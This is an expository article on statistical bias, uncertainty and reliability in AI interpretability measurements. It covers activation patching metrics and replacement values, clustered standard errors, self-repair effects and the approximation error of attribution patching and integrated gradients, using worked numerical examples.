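# Bias and reliability of quantitative measurements in AI interpretability

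## What an interpretability number estimates

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, often billions of them, and leaves no record of what each one does. To find out, researchers measure such things as how much a component contributes to an answer, how accurately a classifier can read a concept from the network's internal state, or how long a piece of information persists as the network works through a text. Each published figure is an estimate, because it comes from a finite set of inputs and a procedure with settings that someone chose. As with an opinion poll, a reader can ask what quantity the figure estimates and how far off it might be.

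### What researchers measure

Most of this work concerns language models built on the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers, a vector. The values it computes between input and output are its activations. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's initial representation. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so the residual stream at any layer is the sum of the initial representation and everything the earlier layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this property as central to this kind of analysis. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every position it can draw on and adds a weighted mix of their contents.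 Multi-layer perceptrons transform each position separately. Finally, the network gives every possible next token a score, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

Activation patching measures how much a component affects a network's output by changing the component's activation. A researcher runs the network on a prompt, replaces one activation with its value from another prompt (usually a corrupted version of the first), lets the rest of the computation run, and records the change in the output. Some studies substitute zero or an average activation instead. The measured effect is in the units of the output, such as 1.2 logits.

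Patching thousands of components separately takes thousands of runs. Attribution patching avoids most of them by multiplying the difference between an activation's original and patched-in values by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. This gives a score for every connection in the network after two forward passes and one backward pass. Other attribution methods score the words of the input. Each score represents a share of the responsibility for an output. Researchers often keep the highest-scoring components and call the resulting subnetwork a circuit.

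A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. The reported number is the probe's accuracy on examples held out from training. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information in a form the probe can read, but the network may never use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model trained to approximate a network's activation vectors, each as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It gives every feature a strength on every token. Researchers judge an SAE by how much of the activations' variance it fails to reproduce, how many features it uses per token, and how well the original network performs when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

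### One head, ten prompts

An invented example illustrates the statistical terms. A language model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A researcher wants to know how much one attention head contributes, and measures the model's lead for the right name, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The lead on this prompt is 3.4 and falls to 2.2 when the researcher patches the head, so the effect is 1.2 logits. Ten prompts of the same kind give effects of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9, with a mean of 1.0.

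The estimand is the quantity a study is meant to estimate, which here is the mean effect of patching this head over all prompts of this kind. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative research, urges researchers to state it in terms that exist outside any statistical model. International guidance from 2019 calls for researchers to specify the estimands of clinical trials, and *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* lists five attributes: the population, the treatment conditions, the outcome variable, the handling of events that disrupt the treatment, and the summary measure. Four of these carry over directly, since the population is the set of two-name prompts, the treatment is the patch, the outcome is the lead in logits, and the summary is the mean. Disruptive events have a rough counterpart in prompts that the model answers wrongly before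 patching, and the estimand depends on whether the researcher keeps or drops them.

The estimator is the procedure that turns data into a guess, here averaging the effects on ten random prompts. The estimate is the guess it produces, 1.0.

The ten effects have a standard deviation of 0.50. Dividing that by their mean gives the coefficient of variation, also 0.50. That much spread is realistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact effects for the connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean.

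Another researcher with ten different prompts might get 0.9 or 1.2. The variance of an estimator measures how widely such estimates scatter over repeated samples, and the standard error is the square root of that variance. A researcher can approximate the standard error from a single study. For an average of independent values, it is the standard deviation of the values divided by the square root of the sample size. Here that is 0.50/√10, or about 0.16, and halving it would take forty prompts.

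A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, uses the standard formula of the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.69 to 1.31. If many researchers drew large samples and computed intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the estimand. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists that reading among several common mistakes. The interval also does not describe single prompts, and only six of the ten effects fall inside it.

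Ten prompts are also too few for the recipe. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. The textbook correction for small samples widens the interval to 0.64–1.36, but it still assumes that the individual effects roughly follow a bell curve.

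The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling. The researcher draws ten values at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some can repeat and others can be left out, and then recomputes the mean. One such sample might have a mean of 1.14. Over a few thousand samples, the means have a standard deviation of about 0.15, close to the 0.16 from the formula. The bootstrap adds little for a plain average, and Miller considers it unnecessary in that case. It is more useful when there is no simple formula for the uncertainty, as with the overlap between two circuits.

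Bias is the difference between an estimator's average result and the estimand. The average of exact effects over randomly drawn prompts is unbiased, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the long run. Suppose the true mean effect is 1.1, but the researcher uses a quick gradient formula that underestimates this head's effect by 20%. The estimates will centre on 0.88, a bias of −0.22. Using a thousand prompts would bring the standard error below 0.02 but would not change the bias, so the study would report a narrow interval around 0.88 instead of 1.1.

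A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. The mean effect of patching the head is identifiable, because it can be estimated as precisely as needed by using enough prompts. The claim that the model works out who receives the drink in this head may not be. Suppose that a second head also has a mean effect of 1.0, and that a circuit built around either head gives the right name every time. More prompts would make both measurements more precise, but they wouldn't help us choose between the two circuits. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They argue that the effect of a fully specified intervention is identifiable, but the claim that a component with a large effect is the locus of a mechanism is not, because networks often contain several pathways that would each suffice.

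### Four sources of error

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard trace the instability of circuits to the choice of inputs, approximate formulas and the method's settings. These factors also affect other interpretability measurements, as does selective reporting.

Sampling error comes from the particular inputs in the study. It is the only one of the four that the standard error describes, and the simple formula is accurate only when the inputs are independent. Prompts often come in related groups, such as copies of one sentence with different names. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. A sample can also miss part of the population. Even many prompts generated from one template and a short list of English first names provide little evidence about names in general.

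Approximation error arises when researchers estimate a quantity with a formula that takes less compute than calculating it exactly. Exact patching of every connection takes roughly two forward passes per connection per prompt, so researchers nearly always approximate it for large models. The error can be a steady bias, as with the formula that runs 20% low, or it can vary from prompt to prompt and add to the scatter. Researchers can measure its size only by comparing the approximate values with exact ones.

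Selection error enters when a researcher computes many numbers and reports the most striking. If a hundred heads have no effect on average, and each is measured on ten prompts with a standard error of 0.16 logits, the largest of the hundred estimates will average about 0.4 logits, assuming the errors are independent and roughly normal. That is two and a half standard errors above zero, so it looks like a discovery when reported alone. Brain researchers once got a similar false finding from a dead salmon. The same error arises less formally when researchers choose which examples to show. Barez and colleagues complain that published work often presents carefully chosen cases, or behaviours on which the method does well, and may leave out its failures.

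Specification error is the part of a result that depends on choices such as the metric, the baseline and the hyperparameters (the settings of the procedure). For example, on the first prompt the model's lead fell from 3.4 to 2.2 logits. Counting only the two names, its probability for "Mary" fell from 97% to 90%. On a harder prompt, the same drop of 1.2 logits might take the lead from 1.0 to −0.2 and the probability from 73% to 45%. The head's effect is then equal on both prompts when measured in logits, but four times as large on the second when measured in probability. "Error" is a slightly awkward word, since neither metric is wrong and the two define different estimands. The mistake is to report a figure under one specification as though it were a property of the head.

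More prompts reduce the sampling error, along with any part of the approximation error that averages out. The rest stays.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who design tests distinguish a measurement's reliability from its validity. Reliability, which they express as a coefficient, is how consistent the results are when the measurement is repeated. Validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, defines construct validity in this way. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scheme for evaluating interpretability methods, which lists stability and causal validity separately.

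Software can easily produce measurements that are reliable but biased. Running the biased gradient formula twice on the same prompts gives exactly 0.88 both times, although the true value is 1.1, so repeating the calculation doesn't reveal the bias.

A subtler error is to measure one estimand accurately and draw a conclusion about another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate this with refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request. If a probe on some layer predicts refusals with high accuracy on every new batch of prompts, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer. It does not show that the layer produces refusals, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. To estimate the effect of the activations on refusal, which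 is a different quantity, researchers have to change the activations. Even a successful intervention supports a claim only about the conditions tested. It leaves open whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, or whether the result would hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards).

This slippage seems common. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions needed for its evidence to settle its causal claim. The papers repeatedly offered a good score on some validation metric as causal support, but Lin and Liu argue that validation is not identification. A second audit, with two human coders and a sample of 30, had similar results, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

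### Does a deterministic network need statistics?

Given the same input, a trained network computes the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences on parallel hardware. A researcher with access to the weights can read every activation and alter any of them. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on the meaning of the field's name, contrasts networks with the human brain on this point. Noise and partial observation, the problems statistics exists to handle, are therefore mostly absent when a researcher measures a network's activations on a given input.

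Some interpretability numbers have no sampling error. If a claim covers only one prompt, one corrupted version of it, one metric and one exact patch, and the metric falls from 3.4 to 2.2, the effect is 1.2 and there is no standard error to report. The same holds when the population is small enough to run in full. For example, a toy network that adds two whole numbers below 100 has 10,000 possible inputs, so an average over all of them is the estimand itself.

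Papers usually go beyond claims like these to broader ones, such as "This head tracks names", which also cover prompts that nobody has run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats the network's functions as deterministic and the inputs as random draws from a distribution that represents the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompts are also random draws, so a second researcher who corrupts the same sentences differently will get different effects from the same network.

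Miller's analysis of test scores shows how little determinism helps. The variance of an average score is the sum of two terms divided by the number of questions. The first term is the variance between questions, and the second is the average variance of the model's score on a single question. In Miller's example, where answers are right or wrong and difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, these are 1/12 and 1/6. Using the model's probability for the correct answer, instead of sampling an answer, removes the second term, which is two thirds of the variance. The remaining third comes from which questions were on the test. Forcing the model always to give its most probable answer does not reduce the total variance in this example. It also removes the second term, but it raises the first to 1/4, which was the original total. Patching effects computed from logits have no randomness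 within a prompt, so all the scatter in the ten effects above is between prompts.

Many claims reach beyond a single network too. The claim that a type of language model develops a certain kind of attention head is about training runs, which differ in their random starting weights and the order of their data. A study of one trained model can't estimate the variation between runs, because the usual formula for a standard deviation gives zero divided by zero for a sample of one. The same problem arises with SAEs even when the network is fixed, because their training also starts from random values and is sensitive to them.

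Full observability guarantees access to the data but leaves the explanation open. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say the field's attention is moving from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) suggest why, since they turned up several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal states.

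## Effect sizes from activation patching

Other names for activation patching include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Patching the same head in the same model can produce very different effect sizes, depending on the direction of the patch, the output metric, the replacement value and the averaging method.

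### One measurement

A common version takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, "Mary gave" replaces "John gave", so the right answer becomes "John". In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again while the researcher overwrites one head's activation with the stored clean value. A metric m turns each output into a number. Suppose that m is the lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits, and that it is 3.4 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and −1.4 in the patched run. Then:

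indirect effect = m(patched) − m(corrupted) = −1.4 − (−3.0) = 1.6 logits

normalised effect = [m(patched) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)] = 1.6 / 6.4 = 0.25

A normalised effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean score. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible. The researcher measures the effect on every prompt and averages the results.

The example in the previous section went the other way. There the researcher put the corrupted activation into the clean run, and the lead fell from 3.4 to 2.2, an effect of 1.2. Researchers call that direction noising, and the one above denoising. It is tempting to treat them as two estimates of one quantity, but Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that they have different estimands:

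noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much the head's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. In the invented example it is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, but it can be far larger. In GPT-2 small, head 9 of layer 9 contributes most to naming the right person under denoising, with an effect of 2.575 logits, but ranks twelfth under noising, with an effect of 0.294. Both the denoising and the noising effect have been called the "natural indirect effect", under different conventions in the causal-inference literature, so a paper that gives only that name does not specify which effect it estimates.

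The gap between the two directions depends heavily on how different the prompts are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head both ways and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differ by one word, and 0.919 on the two-name task, indirect object identification (IOI), when the corruption only swapped names. When the corrupted IOI prompt used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509 in the same model and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The interaction vanishes if the later layers respond linearly to the changes, and it is bounded by the size of those changes, so it stays small when the prompts are similar. It was essentially zero in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs. Circuit methods are often tested on such models, where this problem would rarely show up.

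### The output metric

The size of the patch's effect in the three runs above also depends on the metric. Between the two names alone, the probability of "Mary" is 97% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 20% in the patched run, so the patch closes 16% of the gap in probability, compared with 25% in logits. Another common metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The effect is then how much the patch lowers the output's divergence from the clean run, here by 49%, from 2.81 to 1.43.

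*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) is an early systematic comparison of these choices. It patched each attention head in GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over heads. Two heads in the known circuit push the model towards the wrong name. When the corruption was a name swap, logit difference detected both heads, but probability detected only one.

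The probability metric missed one head because a probability cannot fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The missed head scored −0.022, and the standard deviation over heads was 0.015. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the answer's probability in the corrupted run fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both heads. The logit difference still detected both. They also recommend it because it cancels out the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally.

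Later work has mostly kept to logits, with variations. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses questions with four options and compares the change in the right answer's logit with the change in the average logit of all four. This detects components that help by lowering the logits of wrong answers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) argues for also reporting the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, since raw logits can mislead when neighbouring tokens absorb much of the probability. For tasks with many right answers, such as naming any year later than a given one, the paper subtracts the total probability of the invalid years from that of the valid ones. This difference can fall to −1, while a single probability can only fall to 0, but the floor still matters. If the corrupted run already strongly favours the wrong answer,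 a head that pushes further in that direction can barely lower the metric.

### The replacement value

Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Token swaps replace the key words with similar ones, changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", for example. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the words' vectors. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effects of the multi-layer perceptrons around layer 16. Earlier researchers had taken such a peak as a sign of where the model recalls facts. The peak was barely visible with token swaps, and across several versions of the experiment it was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, token swaps gave the sharper peak.

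Noise seems to disturb more than the information it is meant to remove. On clean IOI prompts, the heads that copy the right name give it 58% of their attention. Under noise, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide these name-copying heads restored the right name's full lead over the other name after a token swap (a normalised effect of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps wherever suitable words exist. The choice of word also matters, because changing the second mention of the repeated name detected only one of the three name-copying heads, while changing the first two names in the sentence usually detected all three.

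Ablation studies start from the clean prompt and replace a component's activation with a value meant to be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the main options. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with an average over some reference prompts, and resample ablation with the value from another prompt. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference prompts. It gives the example of a tiny compiled transformer that computes the share of x's in a string. One of the transformer's connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. That connection is essential under zero ablation but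 irrelevant under resample ablation. The two procedures estimate different quantities, and the researcher has to decide whether knowing the positions is part of the task.

Published results depend heavily on how the patching is done. The original study of the IOI circuit reported that the circuit alone recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement value, the token positions and the type of component, and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%.

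An unsuitable replacement value can also reduce the model's performance by more than the loss of the component's information would. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component with the constant that reduces performance least, which gives the smallest measured effect of any method that removes all of the component's information about the input. If another such method gives a larger effect, the excess comes from feeding later layers a misleading value.

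*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) puts these methods on a single scale. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. When the model is given the true statement, the clean value (3) is a dose of +1, the midpoint (2) is 0, and the value from the opposite statement (1) is −1. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −2, well past the value from the opposite statement. A dataset mean of 2.2 would be a dose of +0.2, leaving a little of the original signal in place. For a neuron with activations of 1 and −1, zero ablation would land exactly on the midpoint. "We ablated the neuron" can therefore describe interventions of quite different strengths, even within one study.

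Substituting real activations can still produce unnatural states, because a patched model combines parts of two runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found activations outside their natural range under several popular methods, and proved that, in a simple setting, patching individual coordinates must eventually produce them. Some of these activations are harmless, so finding one isn't enough to discredit a result.

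### Averaging ratios

Normalising can also distort averages over prompts. If three prompts have effects of 2, 2 and 0.4 logits, and gaps between clean and corrupted scores of 4, 4 and 0.2 logits, their normalised effects are 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0. The mean is 1.0, which looks like complete recovery. Dividing the total effect by the total gap instead gives 4.4/8.2, or 0.54.

The mean of ratios estimates the average fraction restored per prompt, with every prompt counting equally. The ratio of means estimates the fraction of the total gap that the patch restores over the whole set. It is also an average of the same three ratios, but weighted by the size of the gap, so the third prompt gets 2% of the weight instead of a third. A researcher who wants the ratio of means but reports the mean of ratios has a bias of 0.46 in a population with this mix of prompts, however many the study uses. (The ratio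 of means has a small bias of its own because its denominator is also an estimate, but that bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.)

The mean of ratios is also much less stable, since one prompt with a gap close to zero can dominate it. Miller and colleagues found this in the IOI circuit, which the original study had scored by averaging before dividing. When they divided first, the score rose substantially, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

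Recent papers handle this in different ways:

- *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) divides prompt by prompt. Its gaps average 10 to 13 logits, which makes tiny denominators less of a worry.
- *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small gaps, keeping 229 of 256 on one task. This stabilises the average but changes the estimand, which now covers only prompts where the corruption made a sizeable difference.
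- *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses the ratio of means and recomputes both means in every bootstrap sample, so the interval includes the uncertainty in the denominator.

The ratio of means looks like the safer default if the paper also reports the effect in logits. The mean of ratios makes sense when the claim is about the typical prompt and no gap is near zero.

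### The standard error and the template problem

For n independent prompts with effects e₁ to eₙ and mean ē, the standard error of the mean effect is

SE = √[ Σ(eᵢ − ē)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

which comes to 0.16 logits for the ten prompts in the previous section. For a ratio of means R, the usual approximation replaces eᵢ − ē with eᵢ − R·dᵢ, where dᵢ is the prompt's gap, and divides the result by the mean gap. In the three-prompt example this gives 0.05, against 0.50 for the mean of ratios. Three prompts are too few to trust either figure, but the contrast is typical of data with one tiny denominator.

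Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that patching results are usually reported as single numbers, without confidence intervals. The paper proposes defining each result as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Its intervals stay valid even if the researcher checks the results during the experiment and stops once the estimate looks precise enough, which would invalidate an ordinary interval.

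Where papers do give intervals, the assumption that prompts are independent is often doubtful. The standard IOI prompts fill only 15 sentence templates with different names. If a head has an unusually large effect on one prompt about going to the shop, it will tend to have a similar effect on other prompts from the same template, so each extra prompt adds little information.

Suppose that a study uses 300 prompts, 20 from each of 15 templates, that the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that differences between templates account for a fifth of the variance. The simple formula gives a standard error of 0.029. The correct value is

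√(0.05/15 + 0.20/300) = 0.063

where 0.05 is the variance between templates and 0.20 the variance within them. A 95% interval around a mean of 1.0 widens from about ±0.06 to ±0.14, including a correction for the small number of templates. The 300 prompts are worth about 62 independent ones. Generating a million prompts from the same templates would bring the standard error down only to 0.058, because the first term depends on the number of templates alone.

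Researchers can estimate this from the data by adding up the deviations within each template before squaring them:

clustered SE = (1/n) · √[ G/(G − 1) · Σ over templates (sum of eᵢ − ē within the template)² ]

where G is the number of templates. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a study of model training, applies this formula to an exam of 889 questions from 25 templates. In the third round of training, only one of four runs had a clustered interval that excluded zero. The widening can be dramatic elsewhere too. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), a software study with hundreds of thousands of lines from little more than a hundred projects, clustering made the intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide. One effect went from a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.22.

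For statistics without a simple formula, the bootstrap can resample whole groups. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) makes several edits to each original example, so it resamples the examples and keeps each one's edits together. The same method suits a patching study that pairs each clean prompt with several corrupted ones. But no method gives reliable results with very few groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that intervals based on the normal distribution also fail for clustered questions when data are scarce.

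How much this matters depends on the population the claim covers. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) uses the simple formula to compute error bars for 1,584 intervention effects built from combinations of the twelve months. These bars are probably too narrow for a claim about reasoning about dates in general, while a claim about only those combinations has no sampling error to report. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that when groups are uneven, the average over units and the average over clusters are different estimands. A template with a hundred copies would dominate the average over units but count only once in the average over clusters.

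The evidence on how strongly templates affect interpretability results is mixed. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit consistently scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence rather than second, but *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording an instruction changed a circuit about as much as drawing new data did. Clustering takes almost no compute, so it is worth doing even if template effects are small.

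### When other components take over

Suppose one head adds 2.0 logits to the model's lead for the right name. When a researcher ablates it, a later head that was contributing nothing starts adding 1.6, so the lead falls by only 0.4. Ablating the later head alone changes nothing. Ablating both lowers the lead by 2.0, although their individual effects add up to only 0.4.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this behaviour in *The Hydra Effect*. They ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's activations with those from other prompts. For each layer, they compared the total effect of the ablation with the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logits when later layers don't respond. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as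 large because an ablation should also disrupt later layers. In the middle of the network, where the response was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was partial on average but varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original effect. Part of it came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains. As a rough indication, they estimated that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They also argue that self-repair does limited damage to circuit research, because a few components matter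 so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate leaves them near the top of the ranking.

The underestimate can be large in the IOI circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the circuit's three main name-copying heads, and the model's lead of 2.57 logits changed by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues substituted activations from prompts with unrelated names and found less consistent backup. One backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 logits once the main heads were gone, but three others hardly changed. The amount of backup a study finds therefore also seems to depend on the replacement value.

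Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backup components switch on after an ablation. They argue that later components were already opposing the ablated one, so removing it also removes the opposition. If a neuron adds 1.0 logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the first changes the output by 0.3. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of 81 downstream components responded roughly in proportion to the signal removed, as this account predicts, though the test is narrow. Whether a later component responds in proportion or stays inactive until another fails affects how to interpret the single-component effect. If the later component was already opposing the neuron, 0.3 is a fair measure of the neuron's net contribution to the output, although it understates what the neuron writes. If the later component was an inactive backup, a small effect shows that the model can do without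 the ablated component, but is weak evidence about whether the model normally relies on it.

In both cases the estimand is the change in output when one component is replaced and the others are free to respond. More data on this estimand cannot settle whether a head is unimportant, because that is a different question. Patching in the opposite direction, called denoising, helps with some heads. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that when several components are redundant, patching any one of them into another run can flip the answer even though ablating any one of them cannot. But denoising misses other heads. In GPT-2 small it measured almost no effect for the heads that detect a repeated name, because their signal is useless unless other heads are also processing the clean prompt.

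A more direct remedy is to measure each head before and after ablating the heads already known to matter, and look for effects that grow. Gong and colleagues used this to separate the eight backup heads from the other candidates with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. They prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in every single-head measurement of the intact model. The remedy depends on knowing which heads to ablate. Ablating other sets of three heads did similar damage, but the score fell to 0.40.

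## Attribution scores and their approximation error

Attribution patching exists because large models have too many components to patch one at a time. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating the effects of all the patches at once by treating the network's response to each patch as linear.

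### The gradient shortcut

Let a be a component's activation, a + δ the value the researcher patches in, and M the output metric as a function of that activation. Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The left side is the exact patching effect. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right, the gradient times the activation difference δ. H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The estimate is exact if the output responds linearly to the patch. Otherwise the main error grows with the square of δ, so doubling δ roughly quadruples the error.

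Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same formula to connections, multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023).

The formula can fail badly when a component saturates. Suppose an attention head increases the model's logit lead for "Mary" by 3 times the share of its attention that goes to that name. The share is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is an attention score. In the clean run s is 6 and the share is 99.8%, while in the corrupted run s is −2 and the share is 11.9%. Patching the corrupted score into the clean run lowers the lead by 2.63 logits. But the gradient at s = 6 is 0.0074 logits per unit, and the difference in s is −8, so attribution patching estimates a change of −0.06 logits.

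The formula uses the curve's slope at only one point, where the curve is almost flat. Starting from the corrupted run happens to work well here, giving an estimate of 2.52. If the corrupted score were −6 instead, the curve would be almost flat at both ends, and starting from either run would give an estimate of 0.09, when the true effect would be 2.99.

The choice of metric can cause the same failure for every component at once. Syed and colleagues point out that KL divergence from the clean run reaches its minimum, zero, in the clean run. Its gradient there is therefore zero, so every component gets a score of zero.

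### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), measures the gradient at several points between two inputs and averages the results. Along a single activation's own path, the method rests on an identity:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ · (average of ∇M between a and a + δ)

Software approximates the average over infinitely many points with m steps. In the saturating example, using one step with the gradient at the clean end is the same as attribution patching. Five steps give −2.34 and fifty give −2.61, against a true value of −2.63. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step is more efficient, and gives −2.66 with five steps. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound for the one-sided version, which takes the gradient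 at one end of each step. Each step's error is at most half the slope of the gradient times the square of the step's width, so with equal steps the total error shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

The number of steps needed varies widely. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that about 500 steps were enough to score words for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but used 1,000 for Qwen.

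A common check relies on completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that any shortfall in the sum equals the integration error of the total. But errors in individual scores can cancel in the total. In an image model, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) found a shortfall of under 1% even at the smallest number of steps tested, but the lists of top-scoring paths needed 64 steps to overlap by more than 0.9 with the 512-step lists on most images. Comparing the rankings at m and 2m steps is therefore a better check than the total alone.

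Integrated gradients follows a path from a baseline to the input. The baseline defines what the absence of a feature means, and adding steps along the path does not determine which baseline to use. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image for vision models and a zero vector for text. Each score has the difference between input and baseline as a factor, so a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the black pixels form the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a hyperparameter for this reason. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 images, using a quality score where higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with an average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the image.

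*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combined this method with EAP to get EAP-IG, which scores the connections in a circuit. EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted prompts at the input in m different proportions, computes gradients for each blend and averages them, so the same m steps score every connection. Five steps were enough in GPT-2 small, perhaps because two similar prompts are much closer together than a photograph and a black image. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is no longer zero at the blended inputs.

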